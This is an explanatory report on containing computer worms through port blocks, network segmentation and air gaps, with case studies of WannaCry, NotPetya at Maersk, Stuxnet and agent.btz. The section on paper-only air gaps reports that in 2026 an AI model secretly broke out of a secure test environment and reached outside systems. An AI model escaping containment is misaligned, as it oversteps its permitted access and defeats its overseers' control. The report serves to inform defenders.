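Udell worried that providers would never remove their blocks, even after Microsoft had fixed the flaws that prompted them, and he was largely right. In June 2004, ten months after Blaster appeared, the British cable company NTL extended its blocks to eight more ports, including Slammer's and port 445 (MarkJ, 2004, *NTL Blocks Ports To Prevent Viruses*). Major providers have filtered such ports for years, according to Senki's *Protect Your Network from an Internet Worm during COVID-19*, a guide for network operators.

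Permanent blocks make the internet less open to new uses and give providers a power they could abuse. In an announcement reproduced in Edu-CyberPG's *Port Blocking* (2013), the American technical advisory group BITAG warned that a provider can use port blocking to shut out a whole application, possibly for reasons other than security. But permanent blocks were already in place when WannaCry attacked port 445, which NTL had closed thirteen years earlier.

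### WannaCry: a worm that stopped when it got an answer

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. It spread as a worm by exploiting a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service, which uses port 445. According to DShield, a site that collects firewall logs, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a US National Security Agency tool that exploited it. The worm began spreading at about 08:00 UTC on Friday, 12 May, and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

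As the news spread, network operators urged each other to install the patch and close the port (NANOG's *Please run windows update now*, 2017). But it was a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the worm. He noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered domain, so he registered it that afternoon. If a copy of WannaCry got an answer from the domain, it shut down without encrypting anything or spreading further. By his own account, Hutchins learned only that evening what he had done (MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, 2017).

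Hutchins did not expect this, but registering such domains was routine for him. He had registered several thousand in the previous year to track malicious programs. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that the practice was so common that someone was bound to register this one. WannaCry's creators may have wanted an emergency stop. Hutchins thought it more likely that they were trying to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer even requests for domains that do not exist.

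This defence worked only if an infected machine could reach the domain, so cutting connectivity could disable it. When Hutchins stopped his test machine from reaching the domain, WannaCry encrypted its files. An organisation that disconnected from the internet with an infected machine still running inside would have lost this protection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure that nobody mistook Hutchins's servers for the criminals' and blocked them.

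The registration also stopped only one version of the worm. Three days later, a new version appeared with a different domain, which researchers at a security company registered (Check Point's *WannaCry*, 2017). An attacker could have removed the check, as Hutchins warned at the time. The halt helped mainly by giving people time to install the patch. By the evening of Sunday, 14 May, 44% of general practices in England's National Health Service (NHS) had installed it.

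### The hospitals that disconnected

Trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and other services, had received alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, counted how many of England's 236 trusts the worm affected:

| Effect on the trust | Number of trusts |
|---|---|
| Infected and locked out of devices | 34 |
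| Not reported as infected, but disrupted | 46 |
| Total affected | 80 |

More than half of the affected trusts therefore reported no infection, although some of them had a few infected devices. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had no central advice on what to do. Others had disconnected from the network that links NHS sites, or could not get records and test results from an infected trust that had shut down its own systems. Staff went back to pen and paper.

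The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Nobody recorded how many of the cancellations came from precautionary shutdowns, so it is impossible to compare the harm the shutdowns caused with the harm they prevented. Trusts that shut down their email also could not receive the advice they were waiting for from national bodies, so staff resorted to telephones and WhatsApp.

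With hindsight, the trusts could have cut off much less. According to the National Audit Office, managing the firewalls that faced the internet would have protected organisations whether or not they had installed the patch. But at midday on 12 May, few people knew how WannaCry spread. Disconnecting everything was a reasonable choice for a hospital that knew its computers were out of date, and many hospitals had reason to suspect theirs were. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

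### Speed, warning and the value of the service

| | Slammer | Blaster | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spread widely | Minutes | Hours | Hours |
| Patch available beforehand | 6 months | 26 days | 2 months |
| First provider blocks | Within an hour after | About a day before | Years before |
| Outside use of the port | Very little | Some remote email | Some file sharing |
| Main effect of the blocks | Less congestion | Fewer infections at some providers | Fewer exposed machines |

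An emergency block can prevent infections only if it is imposed quickly. If a provider stops 90% of the worm traffic entering its network while the outbreak outside keeps growing, the incoming worm traffic returns to its old level after about half an hour for Blaster and 28 seconds for Slammer. Most organisations cannot even agree on a response in half an hour. Warning matters more than speed, because a provider that has already blocked the port does not have to react quickly. Cox, unlike PacBell, had its block in place before the worm arrived, just as some towns closed their roads before influenza arrived in 1918.

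A port can stay blocked only if few people need the service that uses it. Providers could block the file-sharing port for years because most home users never shared files across the open internet. They cannot block the web that way, so an attacker can choose a flaw in a service that has to stay open. Donelan argued in 2003 that blocking anything less than every port would be ineffective, because some malicious programs could already use almost any port. This is too strong a claim for a worm tied to one port, but it would be close to true for an AI worm that looks for a different weakness on each machine.

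The permanent blocks left many machines exposed. On 17 May 2017, five days after WannaCry appeared, 499,402 computers in the United States still had port 445 open to the internet. Neubecker (2017), in *35 Companies Could Stop 70% of U.S. Vulnerability to Wanna Cry*, found about 70% of them on the networks of 35 organisations, including hosting companies and a university. Cox, which had been blocking the port since at least 2003, had 2,184. Home routers also hide many computers from the internet, so the block may not be the only reason Cox's number was low.

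About eighteen months after WannaCry, a search still found more than 2 million devices worldwide with port 445 open, according to Cisco's *SMB and the Return of the Worm*. That count is years old and includes patched machines, so it does not show how many devices a similar worm could infect today. In 2020, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in its file-sharing service and again advised companies to block port 445 at the edge of their networks, but warned that this would not stop attacks from inside.

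## Can dividing a network stop malware that is already inside it?

A port block at the edge of a company's network doesn't stop an infected laptop inside from infecting other machines there. Network segmentation, which adds borders inside the network, can confine an outbreak to a few segments, but it often fails when the malware steals a password that works in every segment. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through whole companies in minutes, mostly with stolen passwords.

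### How the borders work

A company might put its office computers, servers and factory equipment in separate segments, also called zones. The firewalls between them should block every connection that is not on an approved list, a policy known as default deny. If office computers can reach only the timesheet service on a payroll server, malware on one of them can attack only that service on the server.

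A firewall generally cannot verify who is using an approved connection. If the same administrators manage both office computers and servers, the firewall has to let them through, and it will also let through malware using a stolen administrator password. Companies therefore need separate administrator accounts for each segment, so that a password stolen from an office computer does not give access to the servers.

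A zero-trust system checks every request for access and doesn't trust a connection more because it comes from inside the network. One of its main tools is microsegmentation, which divides the network into much smaller segments. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends microsegmentation to other federal agencies. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) advises them to introduce zero trust gradually and to protect their most valuable data.

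### How many segments does each infected segment infect?

The reproduction number that Bajardi and colleagues used for whole populations has an equivalent for network segments:

between-segment R = infected machines per segment × chance that each one infects another segment

Suppose each infected segment contains 500 infected machines, and each machine has a 0.1% chance of infecting another segment before somebody cleans it. An infected segment then infects 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of two segments, including the first. If the chance is 0.4%, each infected segment infects two others on average. The outbreak then has about a 20% chance of dying out early, but otherwise it reaches about 80% of the segments.

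Smaller segments help because each contains fewer machines that could spread the malware to other segments. With 50 infected machines per segment and a 0.4% chance of each doing so, the between-segment R is 0.2. But the chance per machine would probably rise, because computers that used to share a segment would still need approved connections to work together across the new borders. It would also be higher for malware that can try many different weaknesses, such as the AI worm built by Guan and colleagues.

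The calculation assumes that each machine succeeds or fails independently, which is false if segments share a password. Suppose a network has 100 segments and a between-segment R of 0.5, and in one segment out of twenty, malware can steal a password that works everywhere. About 91% of outbreaks would still end after a few segments, but the other 9% would reach all 100. A company might contain several outbreaks in a row and wrongly conclude that the borders between its segments were sound.

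### NotPetya at Maersk

The attackers behind NotPetya worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They broke into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a program that about 80% of the country's businesses used to file taxes, and hid malware in its updates. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* dates their access to 14 April 2017 or earlier. The attackers released NotPetya on 27 June. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but its purpose was destruction, and victims who paid had no realistic way to recover their data.

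NotPetya could spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, or by stealing login details from an infected machine and using them to log in to others. CISA found that stolen login details were more effective in most cases. They also let NotPetya reach machines that had Microsoft's patch for the flaw, so one unpatched computer could endanger all the others. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) warned on the day of the attack that a single infected machine was enough to affect a network.

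Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had almost a fifth of the world's sea freight capacity and an office in Odessa that used M.E.Doc. The day before the attack, an administrator whose account worked throughout the company had logged in to the M.E.Doc server to take an inventory. NotPetya stole that administrator's login details first. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the malware infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, by which time it had run out of machines to infect.

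Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect its global network, according to the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Seventeen of the company's 76 port terminals stopped working, and customers could not book shipments. Employees went back to paper and took orders over WhatsApp and private email accounts.

Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, but NotPetya had also destroyed about 150 domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and decide who can use which system. Each controller was supposed to restore the others if they failed, and nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. After calling hundreds of IT staff around the world, the recovery team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office during the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the controller's data,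 so an employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* instead places the surviving copy in Lagos and its destination in Copenhagen. That version comes from a security chief who joined Maersk a year after the attack, and the handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion over Lagos. In both accounts, a power cut saved the copy.

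Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took almost two months. The company lost about 20% of its shipping volume during the outage. Over the whole third quarter, recovery measures reduced container volumes by only 2.5% and raised the cost per container by 3.9%, according to Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017). Maersk estimated that the incident reduced its profits by $250–300 million in total.

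### Most of the losses fell on customers

The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, collected the costs reported by eight large listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly. The table compares these costs with each company's total assets:

| Company | Reported cost | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | 0.7% |
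| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | 1.2% |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | 0.4% |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | 0.3% |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | 0.5% |
| Nuance (dictation software) | $92 million | 1.6% |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | 0.6% |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | 0.04% |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of almost a million trading relationships to find the eight companies' customers. The customers' profits fell significantly after the attack, and by a conservative estimate they lost $7.3 billion, four times their suppliers' losses. The attack was a good natural experiment because it came without warning, in normal economic conditions, and hit companies in several parts of the world at once.

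The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Affected customers used up cash and borrowed more from their banks, which let them maintain investment and employment. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the customers' own customers, so the financial damage mostly stopped with the direct customers.

The two figures total $9.1 billion, close to the White House estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the study excluded companies in Ukraine and Russia as well as government agencies and hospitals.

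### What would segmentation have changed?

Maersk's IT managers had warned about poor segmentation before the attack. Steinberg and colleagues report that the company had planned and budgeted for a redesign of its network security. The redesign never happened because it did not count towards IT executives' pay. They conclude that the damage would have been much smaller if Maersk's machines had not all been on a single network.

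Sekurak's *Jak ransomware skutecznie przejął setki kontrolerów domen na świecie w jednej firmie* (2020) quotes a Maersk employee who had spent two years pushing for tighter control of administrator accounts. He thought segmentation would have slowed the spread, but that the fundamental failure was giving too many accounts too much power.

Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if administrators had had to request temporary admin rights each time they needed them. Nobody can check that number, but the reasoning is plausible, because malware on the Odessa server would probably have found no password that gave access to the rest of the company's network. Banks says Maersk had installed the patch for the Windows flaw, but the employee thought patching would have helped, and Steinberg and colleagues mention complaints about patching, so some machines may have lacked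 the patch.

BlastWave (2025), a security vendor, makes the stronger claim that proper microsegmentation would have confined NotPetya to the zone where it started. To do that, the borders between zones would have had to stop NotPetya even when it used the administrator's password. Machines in every segment normally need to contact a domain controller to check passwords. If the firewall also allowed remote administration over that connection, NotPetya could have infected the controller and spread from there to every other segment.

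Borders inside the network could have saved many machines even if they had only slowed NotPetya. The outbreak finished in seven minutes, and staff needed two hours to disconnect the network. That would have been fast enough if the outbreak had taken a day.

Relative to its assets, the advertising company WPP lost about a twelfth as much as Maersk and less than any of the other companies. Crosignani and colleagues attribute its low losses to its systems not being fully integrated. But an advertising company may also find it easier to work without its computers than a port or a factory does, and one company is too few to separate these explanations.

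After NotPetya, Maersk installed software that automatically disconnects any machine that behaves suspiciously. Banks says that when a related program, Bad Rabbit, later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it did not spread to any other device on the network. He thought the two attacks were similar enough to show that automatic disconnection was worthwhile, although nobody knows how far Bad Rabbit would have spread without it.

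### How good is the newer evidence?

Most studies of segmentation use simulations or small test networks. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) reviews this research. In one experiment, a simulated attack spread less when firewalls divided the network, and a study of smart homes found fewer compromised devices with stronger segmentation. These results confirm that firewalls stop attacks that cannot get past them, but they don't measure how often real attackers can get past them.

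*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) tests a harder case with three virtual machines. A firewall blocked a malicious user, Bob, from a server but let another user, Alice, reach it, so Bob attacked through Alice's machine. The researchers' own system, NetZone, labels network traffic with the permissions of the user behind it, so Bob's limits still apply when his traffic passes through another machine. NetZone stopped all seven attacks in the test. It might help less if the attacker steals the account of an administrator with access to the whole network.

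*Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) demonstrates automatic isolation. When the researchers labelled three robots as infected, their software moved the robots to a separate segment, where the main controller could no longer reach them. The healthy robots kept working. Because the researchers applied the labels themselves, the test did not involve detecting an infection, which may be the hardest part in a real outbreak.

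Much less evidence comes from companies in normal operation. Insurers could compare claims from customers with and without segmented networks, but even a large difference would not prove that segmentation caused it, because a company that segments its network well probably also patches faster and keeps better backups.

### Why segmentation projects fail

Dube (2026), in *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail*, surveyed 400 American network security practitioners who had experienced a failed segmentation project. Respondents rated twelve possible causes on a five-point scale. Fear of disrupting the business had the highest average score, at 4.2, but all twelve averaged at least 3.8. Half the respondents belonged to a group that blamed nearly everything, including unclear goals, unrealistic schedules and poor tools.

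Some of the causes are specific to segmentation. To write a default-deny rule, an administrator has to know which machines exist and which of them need to communicate. An administrator who leaves out a rule can stop a business application, and unnecessary rules leave paths open for malware. Administrators also have to update the rules whenever the applications change. In a smaller group of 34 respondents, who mostly did not blame poor management, 56% said that creating and maintaining the rules took too much manual work.

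The survey covers only failed projects, so it does not measure how often segmentation fails. Dube, who works for the network equipment maker Cisco, also cites an industry survey in which only a third of respondents had fully implemented both large segments and microsegments. Many companies with nominally segmented networks may therefore still have open paths between segments.

### Systems that reach every segment

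Dube's *How segmented is my network?* proposes measuring segmentation as the share of all pairs of machines that the rules forbid to communicate. Testing 97 randomly chosen pairs estimates this share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever the network's size. This is more objective than the usual method of inspecting diagrams and asking experts. Dube acknowledges that the measure does not account for malware moving through several machines in succession.

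That omission matters because a single machine can connect all the segments. A network of 10,000 machines in 20 fully separate segments of 500 scores about 95%. Connecting one management server to every machine lowers the score by only 0.02 percentage points, but malware that takes over the server can then reach the whole network. A random sample of 97 pairs has only about a 2% chance of including that server.

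Most companies have several systems like this, including domain controllers, software for installing updates and inventory tools. Domain controllers are still a common target. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes a case in which attackers probably entered through a company's remote-access service. Microsoft's security software blocked the first account they stole. They then obtained a domain administrator's login details, possibly from machines without the software, and immediately tried to connect to a domain controller.

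Cutting these systems off would prevent employees from logging in and machines from receiving patches. Companies can instead give the systems their own segment and administrator accounts, and allow only the services that other machines need. CISA's advice after NotPetya included limiting administrator accounts and blocking direct connections between employees' computers. Few employees need such connections, so blocking them is one of the less disruptive ways to slow an outbreak within a segment.

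Backup systems also need access to the whole network, so malware that takes them over can destroy the copies along with the originals. Banks concluded that backups attached to the network are not safe and recommended disconnecting them in a weekly rotation. A company that does this may lose up to a week of data in an attack. Without the power cut in Ghana, Maersk would have had no copy of its domain controllers.

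## How do infections cross an air gap?

The domain controller in Ghana survived NotPetya because it was offline, but Maersk could use it only after employees had carried its data out by hand. Organisations that disconnect a system on purpose still have to keep bringing data into it, and the people who carry that data sometimes bring malware too.

### What people carry across

Factories and power stations run on controllers, small industrial computers that usually have no screen or keyboard. Engineers write a controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, and then connect it to the controller. The security company Symantec points out in its 2011 dossier on the Stuxnet worm that many of these Windows computers have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's own network. Software updates and engineering files therefore arrive on removable drives. Maintenance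 contractors also bring laptops they have used at other sites.

Armies have similar needs. Many American officers in the field relied on thumb drives to download combat imagery or share reports, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011).

An air gap drastically reduces contact but does not end it. If somebody carries a drive across the gap once a week, a worm has one chance a week to cross, which is enough if it can stay on the drive until then.

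### Stuxnet and the Natanz enrichment plant

Stuxnet targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, machines with fast-spinning rotors. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, distinguishes two main versions. The first closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges, while the operators' screens replayed normal readings. The second, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors about once a month. It either ran them a third too fast for fifteen minutes or slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again. The rotors often broke anyway, which made the sabotage hard to recognise.

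McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files for the controllers. Later versions also copied themselves to removable drives and across local networks. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the controllers, so they needed a worm that could reach its target on its own.

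The attackers behind Stuxnet probably started by infecting contractors. Each copy of the worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations. Kaspersky, another security company, found that all five worked on industrial control systems in Iran. The attackers infected the same computer at one engineering company in 2009 and again in April 2010, perhaps, Kaspersky suggests, because the company offered one of the shortest routes to their target. How Stuxnet then got into the Natanz enrichment plant is less certain, and Symantec labels its own account speculation.

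The damage Stuxnet did is also uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than the usual breakage, and they considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner estimates that the worm set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years, although he acknowledges that nobody has published how many controllers it infected. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. With so many spares, the loss of 1,000 machines cannot easily explain a two-year delay. The estimate is more plausible if it includes the time engineers spent looking for faults in equipment that had none.

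### How Stuxnet reached 100,000 computers

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet in more than 155 countries, some 60% of them in Iran. The worm spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged drives, and never tried random internet addresses. Langner therefore rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet. Contractors took infected laptops to their other clients, where further contractors picked up the worm, and remote connections between offices carried it to other continents. Since the attackers had started by infecting contractors, much of this spread may never have passed through Natanz.

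The attackers had tried to limit the spread by making each copy on a removable drive delete itself after infecting three computers. But an infected computer could keep infecting new drives, so the limit evidently did not bring R below 1.

Symantec's count includes only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, so it leaves out any behind a working air gap. It also showed no new infections in Iran from 22 August onward, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to those servers. Port blocks had hidden Blaster infections from researchers in the same way.

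### What the gap cost the attackers

The isolation at Natanz made the Stuxnet operation harder, but an air gap alone is not enough. Langner thinks that people who respond to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps have misunderstood the attack, which exploited contractors who had permission to enter.

The target computers probably had no internet access, so the attackers had to build everything needed for the sabotage into the worm in advance. Symantec estimates that this may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner adds that the attackers must have tested the worm on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. The air gap accounts for only part of this work, since sabotaging centrifuges requires expert knowledge of them even when the plant is online. But attackers with a live connection could have watched the results and corrected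 their mistakes.

They also had no way to call off the attack. Langner found nothing in the worm that could disable its code on an infected controller. Newer copies could update older ones on the same local network, but someone still had to carry the update in. After Iran blocked the servers in August 2010, the attackers could no longer send instructions even to infected computers that were online.

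Without a reliable carrier, the attackers also had to choose between secrecy and reach. The early version was so inconspicuous that when somebody submitted a sample to a malware-scanning service in 2007, no antivirus company understood it. The later version used four unpatched Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, which helped it spread but made it look much more suspicious. A little-known Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010.

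### An ordinary worm in secret networks

Crossing an air gap can also take little effort. In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) found a worm called agent.btz on the military's networks for secret and top-secret material. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes it as a variant of a three-year-old worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk. It spread by copying itself from thumb drives to computers and back.

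Nakashima reports that someone in Afghanistan probably used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, instead described an infected drive at a base in the Middle East and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Some officers who worked on the clean-up doubted that a government was behind it. If they were right, an ordinary worm reached top-secret networks without anyone targeting them.

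Getting secrets out was harder. Agent.btz needed instructions from an outside server about what to steal, and the NSA discovered it because it tried to contact that server. Officials found no evidence that it ever got through or that any documents leaked.

In November 2008, the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide, over the objections of officers in the field. New infections subsided in early 2009, but technicians were also disconnecting and cleaning computers, so it is unclear how much the ban contributed. The clean-up took almost fourteen months, and the ban lasted until February 2010.

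### USB drives in every known case

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 known sets of malware that attackers had built for air-gapped networks over fifteen years. All attacked Windows computers and crossed the gap on USB drives. All were designed for spying, and at least one was also designed for sabotage. About half could only send data out, so the attackers could not give the malware new instructions once it was inside the network.

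These are only the attacks that somebody noticed. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their software sends from customers' computers, but air-gapped computers send none. Several of the 17 were active for years before anyone exposed them. An attack that used another route could still be undiscovered.

Later attacks also relied on removable drives. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a government organisation in an EU country from 2022 to 2024. At the embassy, the attackers could exchange data with the isolated computers only when somebody carried a drive across. If that happened once a week, each new instruction would take about a week to arrive. In December 2025, researchers discovered a campaign by a North Korean group (Park,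 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*). The group used removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

ESET considers an air-gapped network to take far more resources to attack than a connected one. Agent.btz seems to contradict this because it reached the secret networks, but as far as officials could tell, no data came back out. Infecting some isolated computer may take only luck, while reaching a particular one and then controlling the malware or getting data out takes substantial resources.

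### Signals through sound, light and radio waves

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev have worked on ways for a computer without a network connection to leak data through sound, light, heat or electromagnetic signals. These experiments assume that malware is already on the computer, though news reports often present them as proof that air gaps do not work. The signals cannot infect a clean computer, because it has no program that would treat a faint sound or a flickering light as instructions.

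These signals also carry large files slowly. At an assumed rate of 1,000 bits per second, sending one gigabyte would take about three months. A password would take less than a second, so a site with very valuable secrets may still have reason to keep phones and cameras away from its computers. But ESET found no publicly documented attack that used them, and it advises organisations to deal with USB drives first.

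### Air gaps that exist only on paper

Some supposedly isolated systems are connected to outside networks, and stricter rules for thumb drives don't protect against a connection that nobody knows about. Shachtman reports that the American military's secret networks, though described as air-gapped, had thin links to the public internet. Langner describes industrial sites where contractors could reach "local" networks remotely. In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models in supposedly isolated tests had reached outside systems. OpenAI's broke out of a secure test environment (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*), while Anthropic's had internet access because of a misconfiguration.

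### Keeping the gap closed

The risk from removable drives depends on how many drives people bring in. Suppose staff carry 500 drives a year into an isolated network, and one in a thousand holds malware that can infect it. The chance of at least one infection that year is 39%. With 50 drives a year, it falls to 5%.

Scanning all 500 drives and catching nine out of ten infected ones would reduce the risk by the same amount. But scanners are best at recognising malware that somebody has already identified, and Stuxnet circulated for more than two years before it was identified. Bringing in fewer drives also protects against unknown malware. The Hacker News (2021) lists other precautions, such as disabling USB ports and restricting which files can run from a drive. More than three quarters of the attacks in ESET's review relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows opening programs on a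 drive automatically, so patches and changed settings would have made many of them harder.

Patches also have to cross the gap. Any update that someone carries in could bring malware with it, but a computer that never gets updates keeps all its known flaws. ESET warns that an air gap does not protect outdated systems from attackers who get across it. One compromise is to bring in updates on a fixed schedule through a single computer that checks them first.

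A one-way link, also called a data diode, can replace some of the drives. If it points outwards, a plant can send readings to its head office, and nothing can come back along the link. If it points inwards, it can carry updates in without letting secrets out, but malware can still arrive with the updates. A one-way link doesn't help if a contractor plugs an infected laptop into the isolated side, which is how Langner thinks attackers get around such defences. A site can reduce this risk by lending contractors laptops that never leave the building.

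Someone also has to check that the gap exists. During the agent.btz clean-up, General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the military's network and went more than a month without an answer. Without a complete list of machines, nobody can confirm that all of them are disconnected. A simple test is to try to reach an outside address from each machine, but staff have to repeat it because a new cable or a changed setting can open a connection at any time. They also need to look for malware on the isolated network, as the NSA's analysts were doing when they found agent.btz.

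## What does disconnection cost?

An air gap around a few computers is inconvenient for their owner. Cutting contact across a city, a company or a country does far more harm, but the outbreak would usually have caused part of that harm anyway. In the United States in 2020, stay-at-home orders explain only about a tenth of the fall in visits to businesses. Disrupted schooling probably did more lasting harm. The cost of internet shutdowns is much less certain, because estimates for the same shutdown can differ more than tenfold depending on the method.

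### How much damage did stay-at-home orders do?

The economists Goolsbee and Syverson found that stay-at-home orders account for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits to American businesses fell in the spring of 2020. A simple comparison of places and weeks with and without orders would attribute nearly all of the fall to the orders, because governments issued them just as people were becoming afraid of the virus. To avoid this error, they compared businesses that were under different rules but in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work. For example, Moline, Illinois, had an order and nearby Davenport, Iowa, never did, but people in both cities read the same news and faced much the same risk.

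Several other patterns suggest that fear drove most of the decline. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more deaths. Customers avoided the busiest shops most. Visits fell by about 8% when the orders began, and rose by only about 5% when some states and counties lifted them.

The comparison would miss any effect that crossed the boundary. If the Illinois order also persuaded people in Iowa to stay at home, their caution would be counted as voluntary. The comparison also leaves out factories and does not measure how much each customer spent. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study by Gupta and colleagues that attributes 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though it could not rule out that the job losses had started earlier. By contrast, *Japan's voluntary lockdown* cites American research that found no significant difference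 in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and those that had not.

Spending data from Scandinavia support the lower estimates. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues compared bank customers in Denmark, which closed much of its economy in March 2020, with customers in Sweden, which did not. Spending fell by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden.

An order that changes behaviour only a little costs little, but it probably prevents few infections as well. There is still an economic case for restricting contact beyond what people would choose, because they give too little weight to the people they might infect. Syverson explains in an article by Chicago Booth, his business school, that people take precautions only as long as the benefit to themselves exceeds the inconvenience.

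### Did closures harm the economy in 1918?

Correia and colleagues, who found fewer deaths in American cities that closed early and extensively, also examined how businesses fared. *Bradstreet's*, a trade journal, regularly described wholesale trade, retail and manufacturing in each city in a word or two, such as "good" or "poor". The researchers turned these descriptions into an index that runs from 0, when all three sectors are described as disrupted, to 100, when none are. Between September 1918 and February 1919, the index fell by 41 points in the strict cities and 52 in the others.

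The strict cities did an estimated 5 points worse after adjusting for differences between the cities, with a margin of error from 15 points worse to 5 points better. A sample of 27 cities is too small to detect a modest harm, but the data make a large one unlikely.

Influenza itself stopped a lot of work. More than a quarter of Bell Telephone's operators in Philadelphia were off sick, and a large meat-packing plant in Omaha was missing 30% of its staff. Cinemas in St Paul lost nearly half their customers while they were still open. But the closures did hurt some people badly. In Salt Lake City, about 1,000 people, including 300 musicians, were out of work for nine weeks.

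A more controversial finding is that strict cities did better in the following years. Manufacturing employment grew 18% more in these cities than in others between 1914 and 1919, or 10% more after adjustment. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, objected that the strict cities had already been growing faster before the pandemic. Many were in the west, where cities like Los Angeles and Seattle were expanding rapidly. After allowing for the earlier trends, they found that the effect of the closures was "a noisy zero", compatible with substantial harm or substantial benefit.

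In *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2020) showed that this criticism relied on flawed population estimates for 1917. The Census Bureau had produced them by extending each city's growth between 1900 and 1910 in a straight line, and its estimate for Spokane was more than 50% above the actual counts in both 1910 and 1920. The criticism is still partly valid, because even a poor estimate for 1917 can show which cities had grown quickly before 1910. Correia and colleagues found the same early difference in growth in their own data, and they describe their evidence as indicative rather than conclusive. The evidence that closures helped the economy is therefore weak, though there is somewhat stronger support for the claim that they did it no great harm.

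Neither result carries over easily to COVID-19. Many cities in 1918 staggered business hours instead of closing businesses, so their measures were lighter than those of 2020. The 1918 influenza also killed far more people of working age, so preventing infections did more to protect the workforce.

### Lost schooling and separated families

Most of the cost of closing schools does not appear in GDP at the time, because pupils are not yet earning. Hanushek (2026), in *Putting Pandemic Learning Loss in Perspective*, estimates this cost from the national tests that American pupils take at about age 13 or 14. Between 2019 and 2022, average scores fell by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics, nearly a year's worth of learning, and by 0.07 in reading. Hanushek uses the relationship between test scores and adult earnings to calculate that the decline will lower these pupils' lifetime earnings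 by 3.9% on average.

Scores fell by a combined 0.14 standard deviations between 2019 and 2022, but not all of that drop came from the pandemic. Scores had been falling since 2013, and they kept falling after 2022. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have produced about 0.05 of the drop. The remaining 0.09 corresponds to about 2.5% of lifetime earnings.

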